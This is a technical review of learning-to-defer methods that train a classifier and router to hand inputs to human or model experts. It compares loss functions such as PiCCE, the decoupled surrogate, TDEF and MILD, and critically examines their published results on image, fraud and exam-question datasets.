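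On ImageNet, with an expert network trained only on dogs, threshold correction and rejector training both beat the standard surrogates at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few images. Threshold correction was slightly better on real images. Rejector training did better on a synthetic problem where a linear model couldn't estimate the class probabilities well. Both methods depend on the first network, so any weakness in its classifier carries over to the final system.

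*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a second step. Its loss uses the model's own predictions during training to cancel the smoothing term, and is still Bayes-consistent. The benefit may depend on the task. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tried an adapted version in models that predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the class, and found no noteworthy difference. That would make sense if each concept has only a few values, because smoothing does less damage with fewer classes.

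Neither the 2024 loss nor rejector training solves the problem of many experts. If the experts are free, β is zero, so the 2024 loss has no smoothing to remove, but the divisor 1 + Σ_j Acc_j(x) still grows as experts are added. Rejector training would start from the classifier that the extra experts had already weakened.

Threshold correction is less certain to fail, because it trains its network with an ordinary softmax loss for the classes and a separate yes-or-no loss for the expert, so the expert's accuracy doesn't divide the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues left post-hoc methods out of their 2026 experiments because these need additional training, so their results don't rule out a version of threshold correction for several experts.

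### Rewarding one correct expert at a time

One way to stop the divisor growing is to reward only one expert on each record. However, choosing the expert with the highest output, and rewarding that expert only if they were right, makes the loss discontinuous. Suppose Doctor 1 was wrong and has an output of 0.30, while Doctor 2 was right and has an output of 0.29. The loss contains no expert term because Doctor 1 has the higher output. If Doctor 2's output rises just above 0.30, the term −log 0.30 appears and the loss jumps by 1.2. A gradient cannot capture this jump, which is also in the wrong direction, since the loss is lower when the doctor who was wrong has the higher output.

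Liu and colleagues avoid the jump by first discarding every expert who was wrong on the record, and then choosing the one with the highest score among the rest. They call the method PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". With cross-entropy, the loss is

−log s_y − log max_{j: m_j = y} s_{K+j},

without the second term if no expert was right. The chosen expert now changes only when two correct experts have equal outputs. Their terms are equal at that point too, so the loss doesn't jump.

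Let V(x) be the probability that at least one expert is right on x. At the minimum, the class outputs under PiCCE are η_k(x)/(1 + V(x)). The divisor never exceeds 2 because V(x) is a probability. With four copies of the 90% expert, V is still 0.9, so the class outputs return to 0.316 and 0.211. Each record also contributes at most two terms, however many experts were right.

The paper proves that when the training loss is minimized, the class with the highest score is always the most probable one. Its proof that the whole system is Bayes-optimal also requires a single best expert for each input. Adding that expert to any group of the others must increase the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding anyone else would. This condition holds, for example, if one expert is at least as accurate as the others on every class and strictly better on some class, and the experts'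 errors are independent given the true class. It can also hold if the best expert is weaker on rare classes. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

With the dog specialists, PiCCE reversed the decline. The accuracy of its softmax version rose from 57.90% with 4 experts to 58.68% with 20, close to the maximum gain of one point calculated above. The one-versus-all version stayed at about 57.6%, which is 24 points higher than the standard version with 20 experts. The tables don't include a classifier trained without experts, so it is unclear whether PiCCE removed all the damage.

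In a variant with overlapping domains, the softmax version's error rose slightly as the pool grew, from 41.23% to 42.07%. But the researchers redrew the domains for each pool size, so the larger pools didn't contain the smaller ones, and the ideal rule's error might have risen too.

They also used real experts. MiceBone is a set of 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes, all labelled by the same eight professional annotators. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue in four classes, with answers from two pathologists who were 87% and 91% accurate. The larger Chaoyang pools add simulated experts with the same settings as these two. The system error rates were:

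| Surrogate | MiceBone, 2 experts | MiceBone, 8 experts | Chaoyang, 2 experts | Chaoyang, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 15.17% | 16.72% | 1.32% | 3.35% |
| PiCCE with softmax | 15.23% | 13.35% | 1.22% | 2.04% |
| One-versus-all | 14.91% | 16.72% | 1.51% | 2.48% |
| PiCCE with one-versus-all | 14.06% | 13.03% | 1.46% | 1.02% |

PiCCE reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. On MiceBone, its softmax version was no better than the standard surrogate with two annotators but clearly better with eight, making about 52 fewer errors on the 1,543 test images. On Chaoyang, its error rate still rose as the pool of experts grew, but by less than half as much as the standard surrogate's.

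### Estimating each expert's accuracy separately

Montreuil and colleagues proposed a different remedy in April 2026, which they call the *decoupled surrogate*. An ordinary softmax over the K class scores gives the class estimates p_k(x). A separate logistic function for each expert gives u_j(x), an estimate of that expert's accuracy. With t_j = 1 if expert j was right on the record and 0 otherwise, the loss is

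−log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j [t_j log u_j + (1 − t_j) log(1 − u_j)].

λ sets how much weight training gives the experts relative to the classes. At the minimum of the training loss, p_k equals η_k and u_j equals Acc_j for any positive λ. The system defers to the expert with the highest u_j if that value exceeds the highest p_k.

With one expert, no fee and λ = 1, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction, so the decoupled surrogate naturally extends their method to several experts. It can handle fees in the same way. After training, a hospital can subtract each doctor's fee from u_j and then compare the result with the classifier, so the fee never affects the classifier's training.

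The derivative of the loss with respect to expert j's score is (λ/J)(u_j − t_j), which doesn't depend on the other experts or the class scores. If four experts are right, training with this loss raises all four scores, whereas PiCCE raises only the highest of the four and lowers the rest. In an example from the paper, two correct experts have outputs of 0.30 and 0.20. Under PiCCE, the derivatives for their scores are −0.40 and +0.40, so gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second at the same rate.

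The paper also bounds how far a system can be from the best possible one. Let E be the amount by which its surrogate loss exceeds the minimum. Its deferral loss then exceeds the minimum by at most

max(2√2, √(2J/λ)) · √E.

If λ/J is at least 1/4, the constant is 2√2, or about 2.83, for a pool of any size. For the softmax surrogate, it is √(2(J + 1)), which is 7.07 for 24 experts. But the full bound still tends to grow with the pool, because E includes the estimation errors of all J experts. If λ/J stays fixed and every expert's accuracy is equally hard to estimate, the experts' contribution to E grows in proportion to J.

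The choice of λ also matters when the classifier and the experts share a network. Montreuil and colleagues recommend keeping λ/J fixed when comparing pools of different sizes. The total weight on the experts then grows with the pool, which could again weaken the shared layers' training on the classes. Keeping λ fixed instead would prevent this, but each expert would get less weight in a larger pool.

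Like the softmax surrogate, the decoupled surrogate trains the classifier even on inputs that an expert will answer, which can waste a small model's capacity. Mozannar and colleagues had already suggested a compromise for one expert, which mixes a loss that encourages specialisation with an ordinary classification loss so that deferred inputs still help to train the classifier. The mixture is no longer realizable H-consistent, so they choose the deferral threshold after training to maximise system accuracy on validation data.

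### PiCCE and the decoupled surrogate on the same data

Montreuil and colleagues compared the two methods, first on a synthetic task with a generalist and a specialist. On 15% of the inputs, the specialist is right 75% of the time, while the generalist and the best possible classifier are each right 60%. Both experts are right on 55% of these inputs, only the specialist on 20%, and only the generalist on 5%. The classifier should answer on all other inputs.

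In five runs, PiCCE never deferred to the specialist. The system trained with the decoupled surrogate sent 99.3% of the rare inputs to the specialist and reached 87.5% overall accuracy, compared with 84.3% for PiCCE. One-versus-all also reached 87.5%, so assessing each expert separately was enough with only two experts.

PiCCE's consistency condition holds in this task, so its loss is lowest when the specialist scores higher than the generalist on the rare inputs. But the loss also has a local minimum where the generalist scores higher. When the generalist leads, its weight in the loss is 60%, the share of rare inputs it gets right, while the specialist's weight is 20%, the share that only the specialist gets right. Fitting those weights makes the generalist's output three times the specialist's, so the generalist stays ahead. When the specialist leads, its weight is 75% and the generalist's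 is 5%, so the specialist stays ahead. The average loss on these inputs is about 0.26 lower with the specialist ahead, but gradient descent can settle at either minimum. The generalist is also right more often on the other inputs, which probably gives it an early lead.

A second synthetic task had 24 experts, and the weaker ones were right only when the stronger ones were. Linear models reached 99.3% accuracy when trained with the decoupled surrogate, 75.5% with PiCCE and 64.6% with the softmax surrogate. This task also satisfies the condition for PiCCE's consistency.

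The CIFAR-10 test used overlapping experts of the same kind and a network trained from scratch:

| Method | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier accuracy, 8 experts | Classifier accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained alone | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Decoupled surrogate | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |

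As intended, PiCCE's system accuracy didn't fall as the pool of experts grew. But its classifier would have been more accurate without any deferral, and a classifier trained alone would have been more accurate still. The decoupled surrogate barely harmed the classifier and gained about one point of accuracy from the experts.

Two losses from the previous section did much worse on this test. The asymmetric softmax measures each expert's score against the class scores, which lets errors about the experts affect the class scores. Its classifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 68.0%. The realizable H-consistent loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u left the classifier at about 10% accuracy, chance level for ten classes.

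With real human annotators on CIFAR-10 images, the decoupled surrogate gave the highest system accuracy for every pool size. The researchers froze the shared layers of a pretrained network and trained only the part that produces the scores. With ten annotators, the classifier was 89.2% accurate with the decoupled surrogate, 89.0% with PiCCE and 88.8% with the softmax surrogate. These small differences suggest that the softmax surrogate harms the classifier mainly through the shared layers. But one-versus-all averaged only 79.9% and varied widely between draws of annotators, so freezing those layers doesn't protect the classifier under every loss.

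The decoupled surrogate can still route badly. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from map data, the experts were five trained models. The classifier trained with the decoupled surrogate was 94.1% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone, but the complete system was only 93.4% accurate. Deferral therefore lowered accuracy, even though always choosing a correct expert when there was one would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points. One possible cause is that the router relies on the highest of five accuracy estimates, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

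The evidence for the two methods comes mostly from different settings. PiCCE's largest gains were on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with experts who each covered their own dog breeds. Montreuil and colleagues ran all the direct comparisons, mainly with experts whose expertise overlaps heavily. They did not include the dog specialists, so it isn't known how the decoupled surrogate would perform in that setting.

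## Routing among fixed experts when one covers most classes

Two-stage training leaves the classifier unchanged, so adding specialists cannot reduce its accuracy. The router can still misroute inputs, especially when one expert is the best choice for most of them and there are few training records where another expert is better.

### Training only the router

In 2023 Mao and colleagues proposed a loss for this setting, which later work calls TDEF. The router has J + 1 scores, one for the fixed classifier and one for each expert, and a softmax turns them into outputs s_0, s_1, …, s_J. In the logistic version, the loss on one training record is

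−1{h(x) = y} log s_0 − Σ_j (1 − c_j(x, y)) log s_j.

The terms for the experts are the same as in the single-stage surrogate. If the classifier was right, the first term now rewards a high output for the classifier as a whole. The router has no scores for the K classes, so it only learns to choose among the classifier and the experts.

When the loss is minimized, each party's output is proportional to one minus its expected cost, which with zero-one costs is its chance of being right. For the ambiguous X-ray, the ideal outputs are 0.252 for the classifier, 0.373 for Doctor 1 and 0.375 for Doctor 2.

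Mao and colleagues proved that the loss is Bayes-consistent. Their bound on the excess deferral loss has one term for each training stage, and with logistic losses each term shrinks with the square root of that stage's excess surrogate loss.

In the CIFAR-10 test without fees, system accuracy rose from 72.63% with one expert to 75.84% with two and 77.68% with three, whereas the accuracy of single-stage systems can fall as experts are added. However, much of the gain may come from the experts' quality rather than their number, because each added expert was a larger network than the one before.

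TDEF has the same weakness as the single-stage cross-entropy surrogate when the router can represent only some functions. If the classifier and one expert are both right about a record, the training loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the router gives each of them 50%, and rises to 4.62 when it gives one of them 99%. The deferral loss is zero in both cases. A limited router may therefore lose accuracy on other inputs to keep these outputs balanced.

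Mao and colleagues proved realizable consistency for TDEF, but only when an expert's cost is a constant fee that doesn't depend on whether the expert is right. If all the fees are positive, a system can reach zero deferral loss only by never deferring, so the guarantee doesn't show that TDEF will find the right specialist.

### When only one expert can be right

In 2025 Mao and colleagues proposed a second two-stage loss to fill this gap. They treat the classifier as one more expert, so J now includes it. The loss on one record is

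Σ_j (Σ_{k≠j} c_k(x, y) − J + 2) Ψ(s_j),

where Ψ is a decreasing function such as −log u or 1 − u. With only two experts, the weight on each expert is simply the other one's cost. In that case the loss is realizable consistent even if both experts are often right about the same input. With three or more experts, the theorem assumes zero-one costs and at most one correct expert on each record.

Under that assumption, if one expert is right, that expert gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The proof then scales up the scores of a perfect router, as in the single-stage case, so the loss approaches zero.

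Disjoint domains satisfy the assumption only if every expert is always wrong outside their own domain. This holds by design in the 2025 experiment because each expert only names classes from their own domain. The two experts from the single-stage test each cover 30% of the classes, and a third covers the remaining 40%. Exactly one expert is therefore right about each image.

Experts who guess among all the classes break the assumption, because some of their guesses are correct. With ten classes and three experts, two of them guessing, at least one guess is correct on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of inputs. With five experts, four of them guessing, the share is 34%. With a hundred classes and three experts, it falls to 2%.

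A competent classifier causes a bigger problem because it counts as one of the experts, so the assumption fails on every input that both it and a specialist get right. The theorem for three or more experts therefore doesn't apply to the hospital, whose model and doctors will agree on most of the easy scans.

If two of three experts are right, the weights are 0 for the correct experts and −1 for the wrong one. With Ψ(u) = −log u, the loss then falls without limit as the wrong expert's output approaches zero, so a single such record can dominate training. With Ψ(u) = 1 − u, the loss is Σ_j c_j s_j plus a term the router can't change, so it is bounded and its minimum is correct however many experts are right. But this loss isn't convex, and it is hard to optimise for the same reasons as its single-stage counterpart.

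The experiment used −log u. The system accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

| Dataset | TDEF | 2025 loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92% | 93.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.99% | 68.70% |
| SVHN | 96.30% | 96.47% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.81% | 46.62% |

Mao and colleagues call these results comparable and claim an advantage only where a perfect rule exists. Exactly one expert is right about each image, so both losses give that expert a weight of 1 and the others 0, which makes the losses identical if the router learns all three scores. But the gaps on the two CIFAR datasets, though small, are larger than the variation between runs would explain, so the two implementations probably differed in some other way. For example, the baseline may have fixed one expert's score, as the original TDEF fixes the classifier's.

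### Expert imbalance

*Expert imbalance* means that one expert has the lowest expected cost on most inputs. This is not a fault in itself. If Expert 1 covers seven of ten equally common classes and charges nothing, a perfect router sends 70% of the inputs to Expert 1. The optimal rule compares expected costs on each input separately, so it does not depend on how often one expert has the lowest.

That rule is hard to learn from a finite set of records. The specialists are the better choice in few records, so the router has little evidence about which inputs to send them. Ignoring them also raises the average error only slightly. If one expert is always right on nine of ten classes and guesses on the tenth, a router that always picks this expert is wrong on only 9% of inputs.

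*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* compares this to ordinary classification with a few common classes and many rare ones, where trained models tend to do badly on the rare ones. The usual remedies, repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight, don't carry over directly because the imbalance here is among experts, not classes. Giving more weight to a rarely chosen expert would also amount to changing that expert's cost, which is supposed to describe real errors and fees.

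### From costs to rewards

The same paper proposes a method called MILD, for Margin-based Imbalanced Learning to Defer. It covers systems in which every option is a fixed expert. The first step is to rewrite the deferral loss as

Σ_k b_k(x, y) · 1{r(x) ≠ k},

leaving out terms that the router can't change. The router thus pays the *reward* b_k of every expert it did not choose. Two definitions of the reward work equally well as exact descriptions of the loss. One is 1 − c_k, which is also the weight in TDEF. The other is the sum of all the other experts' costs, and MILD uses this one in the experiments.

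Averaging over the true class gives each expert's expected reward on x. Dividing these rewards by their total, C(x), makes them add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities P(k | x). Minimising the deferral loss is then the same as an ordinary classification task in which each input's label is an expert drawn with these probabilities, and a wrong prediction on x incurs a loss of C(x). The optimal rule hasn't changed, because the most probable label is always the expert with the lowest expected cost.

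The two definitions lead to different label probabilities, however. On the earlier image, which is probably a 7 or an 8, the three experts are right with probability 0.19, 0.91 and 0.10. The label probabilities are 0.16, 0.76 and 0.08 with 1 − c_k as the reward, and 0.275, 0.475 and 0.25 with MILD's reward. Expert 2 is the right choice both times, but its lead is much smaller with MILD's reward.

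The next table gives the weights that the three losses put on three experts under zero-one costs:

| Experts who are right | TDEF | 2025 loss | MILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Expert 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Experts 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

In each row, the weights differ only by an amount added to all three experts. This amount doesn't affect which expert is best, but it does affect training. MILD's weights are never negative, even if a fee raises a cost above 1, so developers don't have to rescale the costs. But MILD gives some weight to experts who were wrong and the most weight to records that nobody got right, which makes the training signal less clear.

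### A separate margin for each expert

The second step deals with the imbalance. An expert's *margin* on an input is the expert's score minus the highest score of any other expert. MILD gives each expert k a positive number ρ_k, which sets the scale for that expert's margins. Write g_k for the router's score for expert k. The loss on one record is

Σ_k b_k(x, y) log Σ_j exp((g_j − g_k)/ρ_k).

If every ρ_k is 1, this is the usual softmax loss with weights b_k. A smaller ρ_k makes the loss steeper when expert k would have been the right choice.

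The suggested values come from a bound on the router's expected loss on new inputs. The bound has two main parts. One is the training loss, measured with the chosen margins. The other reflects how easily the router could fit the training data by chance, and it is proportional to

√(Σ_k m_k X_k² / ρ_k²),

where m_k is the number of training pairs labelled with expert k and X_k limits the size of the features for that expert. A larger ρ_k reduces the second part but increases the first, because the router must then separate expert k from the others by a wider margin.

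If the ρ_k must add up to a fixed total, the second part is smallest when m_k X_k² / ρ_k³ is the same for every expert, because shifting a little of the total from one expert to another then no longer reduces it. Each ρ_k should therefore be proportional to the cube root of m_k X_k².

If the features are equally large and the labels split 70:20:10, the three experts get 46%, 30% and 24% of the total. Suppose the total is 1 and the router scores the wrong expert one point above the right one, with the remaining expert far behind. The loss is about 2.3 if the right choice was Expert 1, and almost twice that, about 4.2, if it was Expert 3, the specialist with the fewest labels.

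The developers run every expert on the training records, convert the costs into rewards, and start with the margins at their cube-root values. They then minimise the average loss plus a penalty on large model weights, using validation data to choose the strength of the penalty and adjust the margins. The paper describes searching up to 5 above or below a cube-root value. Because that value is below 1, the range includes negative margins, which make no sense, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose their own range.

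The paper also states a theorem that MILD is consistent for any positive margins. A simple case contradicts this. With two experts, let d be Expert 1's score minus Expert 2's. The expected loss is proportional to

P(1 | x) log(1 + exp(−d/ρ_1)) + P(2 | x) log(1 + exp(d/ρ_2)).

This function is convex in d, and its slope at d = 0 is ½[P(2 | x)/ρ_2 − P(1 | x)/ρ_1]. The minimum therefore favours Expert 1 only if P(1 | x)/ρ_1 is greater than P(2 | x)/ρ_2. This rule is correct only when the margins are equal. The published proof relies on a change to the scores preserving certain sums of exponentials, which it does in general only when every margin equals 1.

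With a 90:10 split of labels, the cube-root rule makes ρ_1 about 2.08 times ρ_2. Under MILD's rewards, the ideal router then picks the dominant expert only if the specialist's error rate is more than 2.08 times the dominant expert's. If the dominant expert is wrong 10% of the time on some input and the specialist 15%, the router picks the specialist and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy on that input.

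Unequal margins therefore bias the router towards rare experts, much as extra weight on them would. This bias may be worth accepting if it helps the router learn from few records. It should also do little harm when each expert is always right on some classes and guesses on the rest, because the experts' error rates then differ greatly on most inputs.

### Tests with classes as domains

The image tests used three ways of dividing the classes among experts:

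- three experts covering 70%, 20% and 10% of the classes
- four experts covering 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%
- five experts covering 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%

The synthetic experts, like those in the ten-class example, were always right within their domain and guessed elsewhere. The trained experts were neural networks, each trained on all the images from its own domain and 1% of the images from the other classes. The router was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and there was no separate classifier.

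The first type of cost was the expert's error alone. The second added the fee described earlier, which equals the expert's share of the classes. Under both, a mistake cost 1 regardless of the classes involved.

On CIFAR-10 with synthetic experts, the average deferral losses were as follows. The last column gives the loss with fees if every image goes to the expert who covers its class:

| Domains | Errors only: TDEF | Errors only: MILD | With fees: TDEF | With fees: MILD | With fees: perfect routing |
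|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 0.0520 | 0.0403 | 0.5950 | 0.5779 | 0.54 |
| 50/20/20/10 | 0.0924 | 0.0847 | 0.4421 | 0.4240 | 0.34 |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | 0.1062 | 0.0903 | 0.3684 | 0.3512 | 0.26 |

In the 70/20/10 setup, MILD made 22% fewer errors than TDEF, and with fees it closed about 31% of the gap between TDEF and perfect routing. The largest relative gains were on SVHN, where MILD cut the error rate in the same setup from 4.68% to 2.54%. MILD had the lower loss in all 42 comparisons across the datasets, setups, experts and costs.

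A lower loss with fees doesn't always mean fewer errors. The published shares of inputs sent to each expert can be used to separate fees from errors. With synthetic experts in the 70/20/10 setup on CIFAR-10, MILD had slightly higher fees than TDEF, 0.522 against 0.506 per image, but a lower error rate, 5.6% against 8.9%. With trained experts, MILD had lower fees but more errors. It sent 67% of the images to the cheapest expert, which specialised in a single class, while TDEF sent 44%. MILD's loss was lower, at 0.5242 against 0.5413, but its error rate was about 34%, against 27% for TDEF. A hospital would want to be sure its fees were right before accepting more errors in exchange for lower fees.

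The share of images sent to each expert is also a poor guide to the quality of the routing. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic experts and no fees, TDEF sent the smallest specialist in the 70/20/10 setup only 0.04% of the images. MILD sent it 10.07%, almost exactly the ideal share, but MILD's error rate was only slightly lower, at 33.7% against 34.9%. In the five-expert setup on the same dataset, the two smallest specialists should have received 20% of the images between them. TDEF sent them 10.6% and MILD only 3.7%, but MILD still had the lower error rate, at 56.6% against 58.6%. Part of MILD's advantage may therefore come from better choices among the larger experts.

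TDEF came closest to collapse with two experts who covered 90% and 10% of the classes:

| Dataset | TDEF: loss | TDEF: share sent to Expert 2 | MILD: loss | MILD: share sent to Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0810 | 2.06% | 0.0125 | 9.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0881 | 1.59% | 0.0192 | 8.44% |
| SVHN | 0.0782 | 2.45% | 0.0086 | 9.95% |

TDEF was hardly better than a router that always picks Expert 1, while MILD removed most of the errors. This is the strongest result for MILD, but some of the figures are difficult to reconcile with the other tests. According to the paper, these experts were trained networks. On CIFAR-100, MILD's loss with trained experts was 0.4265 in the 70/20/10 setup and 0.0192 here. Networks trained on small images of 90 classes would normally make far more than 2% errors. The figures would fit better if the experts were always right in their domains, but even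 with such experts, MILD's loss in the 70/20/10 setup was 0.2272. Sorting images into two groups is easier than sorting them into three, though probably not by enough to explain a drop this large.

The tests compare MILD only with TDEF. The paper describes TDEF as the only existing method designed for two-stage deferral to several experts, but three of the paper's four authors had published the 2025 loss for the same setting a year earlier. Comparing MILD with that loss would have been useful, although lucky guesses by the synthetic experts would have violated the loss's main assumption.

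### Routing exam questions among language models

The last test used experts whose strengths don't follow the classes. The experts were three versions of the language model Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. They answered high-school mathematics and world history questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. The router, a much smaller language model, read each question and picked one of the three. All three models had to run on every training question to produce the router's training data, but the trained router needs only one pass per question.

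Without fees, TDEF sent 99.6% of the questions to the largest model and had a loss of 0.438, while MILD sent 83.3% to that model and had a loss of 0.425. The paper emphasises that MILD's shares were close to the best possible ones, under which the largest model answers 82.2% of the questions. But if the other 17.8% are the questions that only a smaller model got right, perfect routing would have lowered the error rate by about 18 percentage points. MILD sent 16.7% of the questions to smaller models and lowered the error rate by 1.3 points, so it must have picked mostly the wrong questions. Even that difference may be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was 8 points for both methods.

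With fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 from the largest model to the smallest, the results were:

| Method | Loss | 7B | 1.5B | 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice with hindsight | not given | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| TDEF | 0.928 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| MILD | 0.813 | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% |

The paper treats TDEF's policy as a collapse. At these prices, however, the largest model is worth choosing over the smallest only if its accuracy is at least 90 points higher, as calculated earlier. The 31.2% figure relies on knowing afterwards which models were right. A router given only the question would rarely predict a 90-point lead, so always choosing the smallest model may be close to optimal.

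TDEF may also have been at a disadvantage. It weights the largest model by 1 minus the cost, so the weight is 0 when that model is right and −1 when it is wrong. Unless the researchers first rescaled the costs, training could only lower the largest model's output, a problem that MILD's rewards avoid.

Three other losses, which treat the choice of expert like ordinary classification, also did worse than MILD. Training with standard cross-entropy gave a loss of 0.985, and a version with more weight on rarely chosen experts gave 0.942. LDAM, an older loss that sets margins by class frequency, gave 0.915.

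An ablation, which removes parts of a method to measure their effect, tested the margins separately. MILD had a loss of 0.884 with equal margins, 0.822 with the cube-root values and 0.813 with tuned margins. The unequal margins therefore account for a little over half of the total improvement of 0.115 over TDEF. MILD with equal margins improved on TDEF by 0.044, probably because of the different rewards.

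When the researchers added random errors of 20% to the estimated costs before training, TDEF's loss rose from 0.928 to 1.054, while MILD's rose only from 0.813 to 0.826. The paper credits the margins for MILD's stability, but the test didn't include MILD with equal margins, so the rewards could be responsible instead. The researchers also changed the fees so that the largest model was the best choice for 95% of the questions. TDEF then used only that model and had a loss of 0.950, while MILD sent 5.4% of the questions elsewhere and had a loss of 0.885.

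For its MMLU test, the paper reports 4,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions from high-school mathematics and high-school world history. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, lists only 507 questions in these subjects, 270 in mathematics and 237 in world history. The training data could have come from the general training set of 99,842 questions in Hugging Face's copy of MMLU, but the two subjects can't supply 2,000 different test questions. If the researchers repeated questions, the test set contains much less evidence than its size suggests, and if the same questions appeared in training, the results are too optimistic.

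The second is the loss of 0.928. TDEF always chose the smallest model, whose fee is 0.1, so that model must have been wrong on 82.8% of the questions and right on 17.2%. MMLU questions have four options, according to Epoch AI's *MMLU* page, so random guessing would get 25% right and give a loss of 0.85. A small model can score below chance if many of its answers are in the wrong format and count as errors, but the paper doesn't mention this.

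MILD's reported loss of 0.813 is also too low for its published shares. Moving a question from the smallest model to the largest lowers the loss by at most 0.1, because avoiding an error saves 1 but the extra fee is 0.9. Moving it to the middle model lowers the loss by at most 0.5. With MILD's shares, the total reduction can't exceed 0.179 × 0.1 + 0.083 × 0.5 = 0.059, so the loss should be at least 0.869. Even routing with perfect hindsight would only lower the loss to 0.837, still above the reported figure.

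These limits assume that both methods answered the same questions, and they may not have. A router that always picks the same model has the same loss whenever it is run on the same questions, yet TDEF's loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.030. Different questions in each run could explain part of the discrepancy, but they would also make the comparison between the two methods less reliable.

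## Learning experts' strengths from incomplete records under limited capacity

The training methods described so far need every expert's answer on every training record, which few organisations have. A bank normally has one analyst review a suspicious application, and a hospital seldom asks all its radiologists to read the same scan. Research datasets are often incomplete too. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, describe a collection of 4,374 chest X-rays labelled by 22 radiologists. Each radiologist read only some of the images, and any two radiologists had few images in common. In the MiceBone dataset, only 8 of the 79 annotators labelled every image.

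Experts also have limited time. If one radiologist is best at every kind of scan, the Bayes-optimal rule sends that person all the work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the average was 50.

### How many cases an estimate needs

The simplest estimate of a_j(y) is the share of class-y cases that expert j got right. With n such cases, its standard error is √(a_j(y)(1 − a_j(y))/n). Suppose an expert gets 80% of them right. The intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions:

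| Cases of class y | Right | Standard error | 95% interval for a_j(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.126 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.040 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

After ten cases, the expert might be no better than a coin toss or almost always right. With a hundred cases, the standard error is only about three times smaller.

Routing depends on comparing experts, which is even harder. Suppose two doctors have true accuracies of 90% and 80% on a disease. If each has seen ten cases, the weaker doctor will score higher 16% of the time, and the two will tie another 21% of the time. With 100 cases each, the weaker doctor will score higher only about 2% of the time.

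An expert's accuracy is hardest to estimate on rare classes because those cases arrive slowly. In the bank data that Alves and colleagues use, 1.1% of applications are fraudulent, so an analyst would have to review about 9,100 random applications to see 100 frauds. Those reviews would also include enough honest applications to estimate the analyst's accuracy on them to within one percentage point. If nine analysts split the applications, with only one reviewing each, the bank would need about 82,000 applications for every analyst to see 100 frauds.

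The bank can estimate each analyst's per-class accuracy faster by choosing which cases they review. This accuracy is measured separately for each true class, so showing analysts more frauds than usual doesn't by itself bias the estimates. Each analyst could review 100 old frauds mixed with honest applications, with the outcomes hidden. The estimates would still be off if analysts noticed the extra fraud and became more suspicious.

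Kerrigan and colleagues stabilize their estimates with a prior, which in effect adds imaginary cases to each row of the confusion matrix. Suppose the prior adds ten cases, nine of them correct. An expert who was right on one of three real cases then gets an estimate of 10/13 = 0.77 instead of 0.33. With 33 correct answers in 100 real cases, the estimate is 42/110 = 0.38, close to the observed 0.33 because the real cases now outweigh the prior.

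They centre the prior on the classifier's training accuracy, which requires no human labels, and use the same value for every class. That suits crowdworkers, whose accuracy varies little between classes. It is a poor guess for a specialist, and the error matters most for rare classes outside the specialist's domain, where there are few real cases to correct it. Their finding that ten labelled images can be enough comes partly from CIFAR-10, where ten images means about one per class, so the result must depend mainly on the prior and the classifier's probabilities.

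In one CIFAR-10 test, merging the classifier's and the human's answers gave an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 6.10% for the classifier alone and 4.62% for the human alone. The method can learn without true labels by alternately estimating the labels and the confusion matrix, but it then needs more human answers. Once deployed, merging requires a human answer on every input, whereas a deferral system can use the estimated accuracies to choose an expert before anyone has answered.

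### DeCCaF: learning from one answer per case

Alves and colleagues designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) for records in which only one analyst reviewed each case. It has a classifier, a model of the analysts' errors and an assigner.

The classifier estimates the probability of fraud from an application's features. It trains on all the records, including cases that analysts will usually handle, so it can take over when the analysts are away.

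The *human expertise model* takes the same features plus a number identifying the analyst, and estimates the probability that this analyst will be right. Each record provides one training example, consisting of the application, who reviewed it and whether they were right. The loss does not include the other analysts' missing answers.

One model covers the whole team, so it can learn from all the analysts' records that everyone struggles with some type of application, while still treating analysts differently where their records differ. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both estimates converge to the true probabilities, which gives the Bayes-optimal rule.

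This also depends on how the bank distributed the old cases. Alves and colleagues assigned them at random. If a bank had always sent the hardest cases to its best analyst, and the features didn't show which cases were hard, the model would underrate that analyst.

To account for unequal costs, both models train with a weight of 1 for each fraud and λ for each honest application, where λ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed fraud.

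The assigner then gives each case in a batch, such as one day's alerts, to one analyst or to the classifier. It maximises the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct decision, subject to a limit on each analyst's workload.

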